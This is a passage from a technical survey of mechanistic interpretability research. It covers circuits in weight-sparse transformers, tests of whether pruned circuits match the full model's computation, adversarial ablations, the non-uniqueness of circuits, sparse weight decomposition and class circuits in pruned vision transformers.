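Part of this gap probably comes from how the method counts edges. The mask removes only nodes, so every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge. In a dense circuit, 20 residual channels feeding 10 neurons count as 200 edges, even if only a handful matter. An edge mask like that of Bhaskar and colleagues could remove the rest, and Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better. The factor of 16 was measured with a node mask and could be smaller with an edge mask.

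Circuit size also depends heavily on the search method. At every target loss, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than a baseline that keeps the nodes with the highest gradient attribution.

To test whether the circuits were necessary, the researchers ablated each circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, although the circuits are a tiny fraction of the network. The model apparently has no complete backup for them, unlike GPT-2 small, which has spare heads for copying names.

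Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights both shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. Longer training also lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger, so a better language model is not necessarily easier to interpret.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Given `print("hello`, the model has to close the string with a double quote rather than a single one, which it does in two steps.

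First, two neurons in the earliest MLP block read the token with the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that there is a quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote. Each writes to its own residual channel.

Then one attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The final token supplies a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the final token. A positive value favours a double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

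Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across the whole pretraining distribution. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Outside the task, they found that one node in the circuit is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere in the training data. They chose this node as a good example, and not all the nodes follow such a clear pattern.

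The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. With so few connections, a researcher might be able to trace this circuit from the weights alone, without a task to guide the search. That would be infeasible in GPT-2 small, where a single MLP neuron has 1,536 incoming and outgoing weights.

### Counting brackets

The circuit for closing lists is more interesting because it led to a prediction about how the model fails. It works in three steps:

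1. The embedding of an open bracket writes to three residual channels, which mark the token as a bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 adds these signals into one value channel. Its query is almost zero, so it attends about equally to every earlier token and outputs the average of the bracket signal. This average stands for the nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. It produces a signal for `]]` only if the query is strong enough, and otherwise puts its attention on a built-in resting place (an attention sink) and outputs almost nothing.

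Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. Among 10 tokens, one bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates flat lists from nested ones. But two brackets among 40 tokens average 0.05, which is below the threshold. If the circuit describes the model correctly, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

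The bracket circuit makes errors as the list grows, and so does the full, unpruned model. These errors follow the strength of the depth channel. Gao and colleagues also put an unmatched open bracket in a code comment before a flat list, which raised the average that the circuit uses to measure depth and led the model to close the list with `]]`. They would not have known to try either input from a circuit that merely reproduced the right answers. The results are therefore better evidence than the circuit's low task loss that it reflects the model's own mechanism.

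Dense models of similar ability fail in the same way, perhaps because they compute the same average. The failure could have another cause, though, and nobody has traced the circuit in these models.

Gao and colleagues produced this tidy account partly by hand, removing components that looked redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate. They warn that rescaling, which is not part of the masking method, can hide superposition. The six channels in the account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have 1,217 more, so this circuit would be hard to read from the weights alone.

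A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, using two attention heads. The first copies the variable's name to the token where the program creates the set or string. The second looks up that name later and copies back the type. The team chose these three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. Masking produced small circuits for all 20 tasks, but small circuits are not always understandable, and most of the tasks have no such explanation.

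### Single weights outside the tasks

The 20 tasks cover very little of what the models do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests the surviving weights on ordinary text instead. A program sets a given MLP weight to zero and collects the places where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short Python function that describes those places, such as "the previous token is a quote".

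To score the description f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f holds:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it only where f holds reduces that rise to 0.002, the recovery is 0.8. The description passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 0.25. f must also hold at no more than half of all positions, since a function that is always true would explain nothing.

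On fresh text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. These models differ in many ways besides sparsity, including their training data. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, 9.6% of the weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes.

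### Cost, scale and unfinished tests

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors get their speed from multiplying large blocks of numbers at once, which works poorly when the zeros are scattered. An H100 graphics processor performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Training also has to compute gradients for the zeroed weights to decide which to restore. Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, but they hope for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

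That is still far off. The model that OpenAI released for the bracket and variable circuits has 0.4 billion parameters, most of them zero. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this problem and the high training cost as unsolved.

The circuits also fall short of causal scrubbing, a strict test of whether an explanation matches a model's computation. If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them must not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, the node must be able to take any value it had on the training data without affecting performance. Mean ablation checks only the node's average value. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

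For the first requirement, the researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two fixed values. This worked for some tasks but not others. The depth channel, for example, needs at least three values, one each for tokens outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but gives evidence that the circuits differ from the model's own computation.

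### Bridges to a dense model

Since frontier models will stay dense, OpenAI sees two ways forward: making sparse training more efficient, or extracting sparse circuits from dense models. Gao and colleagues made an initial attempt at the second approach by training a sparse model alongside a frozen dense one, with a bridge before every attention layer and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

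The bridges learn to predict each model's activations from the other's. Training also penalises any difference between the dense model's output and the output of hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. With L blocks there are 2^L ways to mix the two models, so training uses only hybrids that cross once.

The bridges were tested on a dense model with four layers. In the first test, the input contained a double-quoted string. The quote-type channel in the sparse model was changed to its value for a single quote, and the change was sent across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, `return True` was made to look like `while True`, and the probability of a colon rose less.

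These tests show that the dense model has directions in its activations that carry the same information and affect its output, but not that it computes this information through the same connections, which would be needed to show that it has the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and each test uses one channel that they picked by hand.

### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse ones,

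W ≈ AB.

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few input channels, computes one number and writes it to a few output channels. The solver alternates between improving A and improving B, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. By default, it minimises the error on a sample of real activations, so it uses the limited entries to fit inputs that the model receives in practice.

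The output matrix of an MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 × 768 entries, or about 2.36 million. At 50% sparsity, A and B together have half that many nonzero entries, spread over 768 units, so an average unit has 1,536 edges, compared with 3,840 in an exact but dense factorisation.

Yan and colleagues rank the units by a gradient-based attribution score instead of training a mask. They keep the top k units and set the others to their mean activation. A learned mask over the same units might find smaller circuits, as it did in the sparse models of Gao and colleagues.

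They first replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small with sparse factors and compared the resulting units with those of transcoders, small networks trained to imitate an MLP computation with few active features. At nearly equal language-modelling loss, the sparse factors gave circuits with fewer edges on all four tasks, including IOI and greater-than. Fitting the factors took about 16,000 tokens of text, compared with 2 million for the transcoders. Exact dense factorisations needed more edges than the sparse factors, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

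The pattern held for single matrices in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B. In Qwen3.5-27B, the 50% sparse factorisation used 2,048 tokens, while the transcoders used 67 to 134 million. Results were more mixed for replacing a whole MLP block in GPT-2, where transcoders sometimes did as well or better.

A circuit inside one matrix is also a much weaker result than a circuit for a whole model. The rest of the network still runs normally, so a few units can appear sufficient because the task hardly depends on that matrix. In one variant fitted without any text, three units preserved 96% of GPT-2's performance margin on completing Python documentation, but this does not show that GPT-2 does the task with three units.

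In the more demanding experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors built up from layer to layer, so they fine-tuned the nonzero entries while keeping the zeros fixed. They compared the result with a model of the same size that they trained to be sparse from the start, following Gao and colleagues.

| Model | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
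|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The fine-tuned factors match the sparse model with less than 1% of the training tokens, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The two kinds of circuit were about equally good on the greater-than and gendered-pronoun tasks. On the IOI and Python documentation tasks, removing the circuits made of sparse factors harmed performance, while removing the sparse model's circuits did almost no harm.

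This comparison puts sparse training at a disadvantage. Only 68% of the sparse model's weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and the model had not finished its training schedule. Its circuits could include only MLP neurons, while circuits made of sparse factors could also include parts of the attention layers. IOI depends heavily on attention heads, so a search limited to MLP neurons was likely to miss most of the mechanism.

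Other methods make part of a trained model sparse directly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses further training to make attention sparse without raising the pretraining loss, and reports circuits orders of magnitude smaller than in the dense model. But sparse weights alone may not make a model's computation more modular. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made only its weights more modular.

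Another problem with sparse factors is that many different pairs of sparse matrices can approximate the same W. The units depend on the sample of text, the starting values and the chosen sparsity, so two factorisations of one model may give different circuits for the same behaviour.

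## Tests of whether learned circuits match the model's own computation

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task yet compute the answer differently from the full model. In February 2026, Jacob Drori showed this for weight-sparse models in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues on a smaller scale and compared the circuits with the models they came from.

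### A replication on simple stories

Drori trained four transformers with two layers each on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a set of short stories in plain English.

| Residual channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

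The masks covered three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should continue with "he", and after the same kind of sentence about Mia with "she".
- **Simplified IOI.** After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right word is "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person named.
- **Question marks.** The model should end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop, whichever fits.

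Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On the pronoun and IOI tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question mark task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. The comparison is rough because the models differ in how many nonzero weights they have.

Drori used almost the same pruning method as the original but replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of their means. Zeros gave smaller circuits in all but one comparison, and usually much smaller ones.

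The circuits also looked easy to understand. For one IOI circuit, the pruned model's activations gave a complete and plausible account of the task, but the full model's activations differed. In the pruned model, an attention head's values encode whether a name is male or female. Its keys shrink along the sentence, so the head attends mostly to the beginning and picks up the first name. If that name is female, one of the head's output channels becomes positive and lowers the score of "him".

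### Signs of a different computation

Drori first made the pronoun task nonsensical by changing the target word to "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". By learning a mask, Drori still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the target word. The circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

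The nonsense task is a control for masks, much like the random tags that Hewitt and Liang used for probes. The result is slightly reassuring, since the real task needs a third as many nodes, but 30 nodes is still a tiny circuit for something the model never does. The circuit probably relies on the model's real ability to represent the gender of names, so the mask only has to select nodes that happen to link gender to the two nonsense words. Experiments with masks over random networks had already shown that choosing what to keep can create an ability, but those masks kept a large share of the weights, while this one kept only a few dozen nodes.

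In a circuit for the real pronoun task, all the attention nodes belong to one head in the second layer. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but the circuit contains no query or key nodes, so every attention score is equal and the head averages over all the tokens. The average still depends mostly on the name because the mask kept only value nodes that respond almost exclusively to names. Suppose a sentence has eight tokens, and a value node outputs 4 on the name and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.5, which is weaker than 4 but still shows whether the name is male or female.

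The circuit therefore leaves out the step in which the full model locates the name. Setting the keys to their mean instead of zero would not restore this step, because the keys would still be the same at every position.

Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning:

- A node in an IOI circuit is negative on female names in the pruned model, but positive on male names in the full model.
- Another IOI node carries the gender of the first name to the last token in the pruned model. In the full model, its value at the last token does not depend on the first name.
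- A node in a question circuit separates questions from statements in the pruned model. In the full model, its value at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question.

The first of these is fairly mild, since the node distinguishes male from female names in both models. The other two are more serious, because anyone who labelled those nodes from the pruned model would assign them functions they don't have in the full model.

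Finally, Drori tested the IOI circuits on new sentences. The training sentences always named one man and one woman, so two rules give the right answer:

1. Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
2. Use the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second name.

The two rules give different pronouns when both people in a sentence have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model, with 3,072 channels, was right on 89% of mixed-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it cannot be following the second rule.

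Drori pruned this model 100 times with different starting masks and data orderings, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, so they implemented the second rule, but others generalised correctly. A researcher who ran the method once could therefore have reported either rule as the model's mechanism.

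This error arises partly because the rules give the same answers on the training sentences. Adding same-gender sentences would fix it. But researchers often don't know in advance which rival rules they have to exclude, and they can't tell from a circuit's loss on the training task whether it follows one of them.

### How LayerNorm rewards small circuits

Drori found that LayerNorm is one reason so few nodes can be enough. LayerNorm divides the residual vector by its size just before the model computes its output scores. Removing most of the nodes makes the vector smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and magnifies what is left.

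Suppose 20 nodes each contribute 0.1 towards the right answer, for a total of 2, and the whole vector has a size of 10. The mask keeps four of these nodes and removes almost everything else, which reduces the vector's size to 1.

| | Signal for the right answer | LayerNorm divides by | Signal after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Circuit | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Circuit with frozen scale | 0.4 | 10 | 0.04 |

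The circuit keeps only 4 of the 20 nodes that produce the answer, with a fifth of the full model's evidence, but its final signal is twice as strong as the full model's. It may even assign the answer a higher probability than the full model does.

The last row shows the fix that Drori tried, which researchers have also used on vision transformers. For every batch, he ran the full model, saved the scales that LayerNorm divided by, and used the same scales in the pruned model. With these scales frozen, the circuit in this example would need all 20 nodes to match the full model's signal. In the experiments, freezing the scales led to much larger circuits at the same loss, as expected.

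Freezing the scales did not reliably lead to better circuits. With frozen scales, IOI circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and used them for all 100 runs, so the settings may have happened to suit one model better than the other. Freezing also need not always help here, because it stops the circuit from amplifying weak evidence, but the wrong rule still fits the training sentences just as well.

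### Means, zeros and what remains of a removed node

One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite in earlier experiments. The commenter also thought the changes in nodes and attention patterns were very clear evidence, and wondered what would happen in models trained without LayerNorm.

Drori later regretted setting nodes outside the circuit to zero rather than to their mean activations. He had chosen zeros early on because they gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but he came to think that means might have been more faithful. With means, a circuit for matching a pronoun to a name has about 100 nodes. That is a lot for such a simple task, but a smaller circuit is no better if it doesn't match the model's own computation.

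The choice between means and zeros depends partly on what the circuit should explain. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a 2024 post, gives the example of IOI. With means over IOI sentences, the circuit only has to choose the right name, while with zeros it has to produce a name from scratch. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the choice can also reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

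This does not explain the disagreement about sparse models. Gao and colleagues took their means over general training text, which contains no information about the task. Their mean ablation therefore requires almost the same circuit as zero ablation, except that it keeps each node's average output. LayerNorm may explain part of the difference. Zeros shrink the residual vector more than means do, so LayerNorm scales up the surviving nodes' outputs more. Comparing means and zeros with LayerNorm's scales frozen would test this.

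Drori also tried to test directly whether the circuits contained the right nodes. He removed one node at a time from the full model, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. All the circuits he looked at did poorly on this test. But the missing nodes were often active on nearly every token and had no obvious meaning. They may only keep activations in their normal range, so he was not convinced that a good circuit had to include them.

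### Ablations chosen by an adversary

Another commenter, who works on splitting a network's weights into simple parts, suggested a more general explanation. Learning a mask means selecting which nodes to remove as well as which to keep, so in a large network the mask can remove nodes that matter individually but whose effects cancel out.

Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 2 points. Node A adds 3 points to this lead, node B subtracts 3, and the rest of the model adds 2.

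| Removed nodes | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| Only B | 5 |
| Only A | −1 |

If a mask removes node A but keeps node B, the model gives the wrong answer. Removing both nodes leaves the output unchanged, which makes them appear irrelevant.

The commenter proposed adding an adversary to the search. The mask sets which nodes to keep, and the adversary uses gradient ascent to find which of the other nodes to remove to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit passes only if it works for every combination of removed nodes. In the example, the adversary would remove A and leave B on, which shows that the circuit has to account for both. According to the commenter, this also makes freezing LayerNorm unnecessary, because a circuit cannot depend on a shrunken residual vector if the adversary can switch the other nodes back on.

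In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) used this kind of test on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They first split each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. A node in their circuits is one such piece at one token position. For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", they looked for the nodes that lead the model to predict "her" after "lost".

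The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows that probability when only the chosen nodes remain, when the other nodes are partly switched on at random, and when an adversary sets them.

| Search | Nodes | Others removed | Others random | Others set by adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

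The six-node circuit is easy to interpret. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the next token, and the other detects that a pronoun is likely after "lost". The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess". It has no nodes that suppress the model's other possible answers, and it doesn't need any as long as the mask has removed the nodes that promote those answers. Braun and colleagues found the same two paths among the strongest in the larger circuit, so the small circuit is a useful summary of part of the computation, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the other nodes don't matter.

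The random settings did not reveal this problem because they gave a higher probability than complete removal. An average over random ablations can look good even if one combination of ablations destroys the behaviour.

A second prompt shows even more clearly how ordinary ablation can mislead. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of the attention layer in layer 1 at the last token lowers this to 0.015, so the full model needs that layer. When the same output was removed from the circuit for this prompt, and everything outside the circuit was also removed, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the layer did nothing. With adversarial settings, it fell to 0.021.

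Braun and colleagues think the problem affects much of the research on finding subnetworks. Their evidence covers only a few prompts in one small model, and their nodes are unusual, but the cancelling mechanism is not specific to those nodes. The problem should be worst in fine-grained masks, which allow more combinations of the model's parts.

The test can also be too strict, because an adversary that picks a new combination for every input can exploit the random interference in a large network to break even a correct circuit. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary use one combination for a whole batch of inputs. Braun and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. Even the 150-node circuit falls below the full model's 0.586, so it is still incomplete by this standard.

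An adversary can also look for inputs, rather than ablations, that make a circuit fail. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. They found large failures in the circuits for IOI and for completing Python documentation. Drori's same-gender sentences are a test of this kind, and they revealed the wrong rule without any change to the ablation. Input tests and ablation tests catch different errors, since a circuit may follow the right rule on every input and still leave out nodes that the model uses.

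### Equally good circuits with few shared edges

Drori's 77 circuits gave different answers on new sentences, so at least some of them were wrong. When several circuits all give the right answers, it is less clear whether any of them is wrong. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues argue from such cases that a behaviour does not have a unique circuit. Their main example is the pair of perfectly accurate IOI circuits described earlier, which they found by penalising shared edges and which overlap by only 4.1%.

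They repeated this on eight other tasks, mostly on grammar. Overlaps ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. They describe these overlaps as close to chance, but for IOI the two circuits found shared 96 edges, about twice the roughly 46 that random circuits of the same sizes would share. This was despite the search pushing the overlap down.

Their next experiment is stronger evidence for a common core than they suggest. They ran the IOI search 20 times with the overlap penalty. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. But each circuit contained about 3% of the model's edges, and 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. A circuit of only those 11 edges also got more than 90% of the IOI sentences right.

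Chen, Jin and colleagues then searched within this core and found a circuit of three edges that was still 86.7% accurate. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. No edge reaches the head's queries or keys, so it has to average over all the tokens, like the head in Drori's pronoun circuit.

Attending equally to every token is probably enough for IOI because the wrong name occurs twice in an IOI sentence and the right name only once. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of whatever name it attends to, so equal attention lowers the wrong name's score more. In the full model, the head attends mainly to the right name and so lowers the score of the correct answer. If this explanation is right, the smallest known circuit for IOI uses the head in almost the opposite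 way from the full model.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is necessary on its own. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When the researchers excluded all three edges from the search, they could not find a good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they did find one for each of the two orders in which the names appear, with less than 3.5% of the edges.

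This last result is weaker than it looks, because fixing the order makes the task much easier. If the repeated name always comes second, as in "Mary and John went shopping, and John passed a drink to", the answer is always the first name. A circuit can succeed without detecting that any name is repeated. Such a circuit would implement a different rule, like the wrong one in Drori's experiment.

The training objective also has a large effect on how much circuits vary. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times with two different losses and measured the lowest overlap between any two circuits:

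| Task | Trained to match the model's full output | Trained only to give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34.0% | 6.4% |
| Python documentation | 34.4% | 10.9% |

They suggest that matching the full output adds edges unrelated to the task, which makes the circuits look more consistent than they are. But the full output contains more information about the model, such as its confidence and the probabilities it assigns to other words, so matching it may rule out circuits that reach the right answer in a different way from the model. Gao and colleagues and Drori used a loss based only on the right answer, which many different masks can satisfy.

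Chen, Jin and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is at least 4. If the edges are worth 3, 2, 2 and 1, the pairs {3, 1} and {2, 2} both reach 4 but share no edges. A model with 32,000 edges has far more subsets, so many will have nearly the same total. The proof assumes the contributions add up near a given input, which is only approximately true of a transformer.

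The argument shows that many circuits are sufficient, but not that the model contains many separate mechanisms. In the small example, the model adds up all four edges at once, and the two pairs are two ways of dividing that single sum.

### Redundant inputs as a source of variation

Some of the variation also arises because different runs may keep different inputs of the same OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates by comparing the results of their search in its two directions.

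| Gate | Corrupt one input, keep the rest clean | Restore one input, keep the rest corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The behaviour fails | Nothing changes |
| OR | Nothing changes | The behaviour returns |
| ADDER | The behaviour gets weaker | The behaviour partly returns |

Edges found only by corrupting inputs belong to AND gates, edges found only by restoring inputs belong to OR gates, and edges found both ways belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must return about the same number of edges, because otherwise some ADDER edges will appear in only one list and get the wrong label.

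Chen, Yang and colleagues checked the AND, OR and ADDER gate labels by removing one or two edges leading into the same node of GPT-2 small. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did clearly more damage than removing one.

A comparison of the gates with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand showed that the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This is good evidence that many OR edges are interchangeable, because Wang and colleagues had worked out the heads' functions separately. Two circuits that keep different inputs to such an OR gate should count as the same explanation.

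The share of each type is less informative because it reflects the search method as much as it reflects GPT-2. ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of all three types, whereas learned masks find far more ADDER edges.

Redundant inputs (OR gates) also probably explain only a minority of the differences between runs. Searching in both directions reduced the difference between 1,000-edge IOI circuits by about 90 edges, while circuits of this size with the overlap that Bhaskar and colleagues typically found differ by about 350 to 670 edges. The settings were not identical.

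### When different circuits amount to the same mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether differences between circuits correspond to differences in computation. They asked whether a model copies rare words differently from common ones. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten distractors, followed by the same five words again. The model should then repeat the target. The task is the same however common the words are.

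They used ACDC rather than learned masks to search for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used words from four frequency bands and a control sample that followed natural frequencies. Three runs for each model and word sample gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words looked specialised. They had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But three further results suggest that they do the same thing:

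- Edges found in only one frequency band also improved performance in the others.
- A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.
- Internal activations could be swapped between frequency bands without disrupting the computation.

Repeated runs within a single band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the same five models showed the same pattern.

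A finding of no difference is only useful if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, depending on a cue. With one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and with the other it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference in all six. In the Pythia experiments, the tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences in how single features or token positions are processed.

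The result also depends on keeping only the edges that the search selected. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing edge of each selected node, which raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in these experiments. The extra edges let almost any circuit perform well, which hides real differences between circuits. Node masks always have this problem because they keep all the edges between surviving nodes.

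Bayat Makou and colleagues' measurements are compatible with those of Chen, Jin and colleagues. (Niu is an author of both papers.) Both groups found that equally accurate circuits can have very different edges, and that a small set of shared edges accounts for most of the circuits' performance. They disagree about what the remaining differences mean. Chen, Jin and colleagues call their circuits competing mechanisms, but only Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences affect the computation.

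Their answer may not apply to the circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. ACDC filled in the missing parts with activations from a corrupted prompt, so most of the model stayed close to its normal state. Chen, Jin and colleagues mostly used zeros and deliberately searched for unusual solutions. Some of the circuits they found may be different samples of one distributed computation, while others, such as the one with three edges, may work in a way the full model never does. Testing each pair of circuits on sentences where rival rules give different answers, as Drori did, would help distinguish these cases.

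## Class circuits in pruned and unpruned vision transformers

When Gao and colleagues trained language models to have few weights, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than in dense models. Researchers can get a sparse model with much less computation by training a dense one and then pruning it, which means deleting the weights that matter least. Engineers have long pruned models to save memory and computation. If pruning also made circuits smaller, researchers could make almost any existing model easier to interpret.

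*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) gave some reason to hope that pruning would simplify networks. It reports that the weights of pruned networks often split into clusters more cleanly than in any of 320 random shuffles, although the networks remained "rather monolithic" overall. But clustered weights do not guarantee simple decisions. *Sparse but Not Simpler* tests whether pruning simplifies the decisions themselves by training masks on dense and pruned image classifiers.

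### From image patches to a class

A vision transformer works like the transformers described so far, but its tokens are pieces of an image. The model cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. The model adds one more token, the class token, which gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. At the end, the model uses the class token's vector to compute a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include "American alligator" and "espresso", and picks the class with the highest score. A class circuit is a circuit that reproduces the model's decisions about one of these classes.

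The main model was DeiT-III B/16, which has 12 layers and classifies 83.7% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The researchers also checked some results on a related model, DeiT-B. In each layer of DeiT-III they put a gate on

- 768 values at each of four places: after the two LayerNorms, at the attention output and at the MLP output;
- 3,072 MLP neurons;
- the query, key and value of each of the 12 attention heads.

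Each layer has 6,180 nodes, for a total of 74,160. The gates are the hard switches that Gao and colleagues used. Each class has its own mask, which applies to every image and every token. A node whose gate is closed outputs its mean activation at the same token position.

The researchers chose 100 classes by hand, from 13 groups such as birds, vehicles and food. To find the alligator circuit, they trained a mask on pictures of alligators and an equal number of other pictures. The mask only has to preserve the choice between "alligator" and its strongest rival. If z is the alligator score and r is the highest score among the other 999 classes, the circuit's probability for "alligator" is

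exp(z) / (exp(z) + exp(r)).

This is above 50% exactly when "alligator" is the circuit's answer. Suppose "alligator" scores 5 and ten other classes each score 4. The formula gives 73%. Counting all ten rivals would give only 21%, even though "alligator" would still be the top answer.

### Pruning and the finetuned control

The main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, then deletes the lowest-scoring 70% or 90% of the weights leading into each output. Magnitude pruning, the simpler alternative, ignores the inputs and deletes the smallest weights.

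Pruning damages a model, so the researchers trained the surviving weights for two more epochs. They trained some models on the correct labels and others to match the dense model's predictions, which is known as distillation. With label training, accuracy was 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90% sparsity.

Two epochs of training on labels also lowered the accuracy of the dense, unpruned model, from 83.7% to 81.6%. So about two of the three points lost at 70% sparsity may be due to this training rather than the missing weights. The finetuned dense model is therefore the right comparison for pruned models trained on labels. Distillation doesn't need this control, because the dense model already matches its own predictions.

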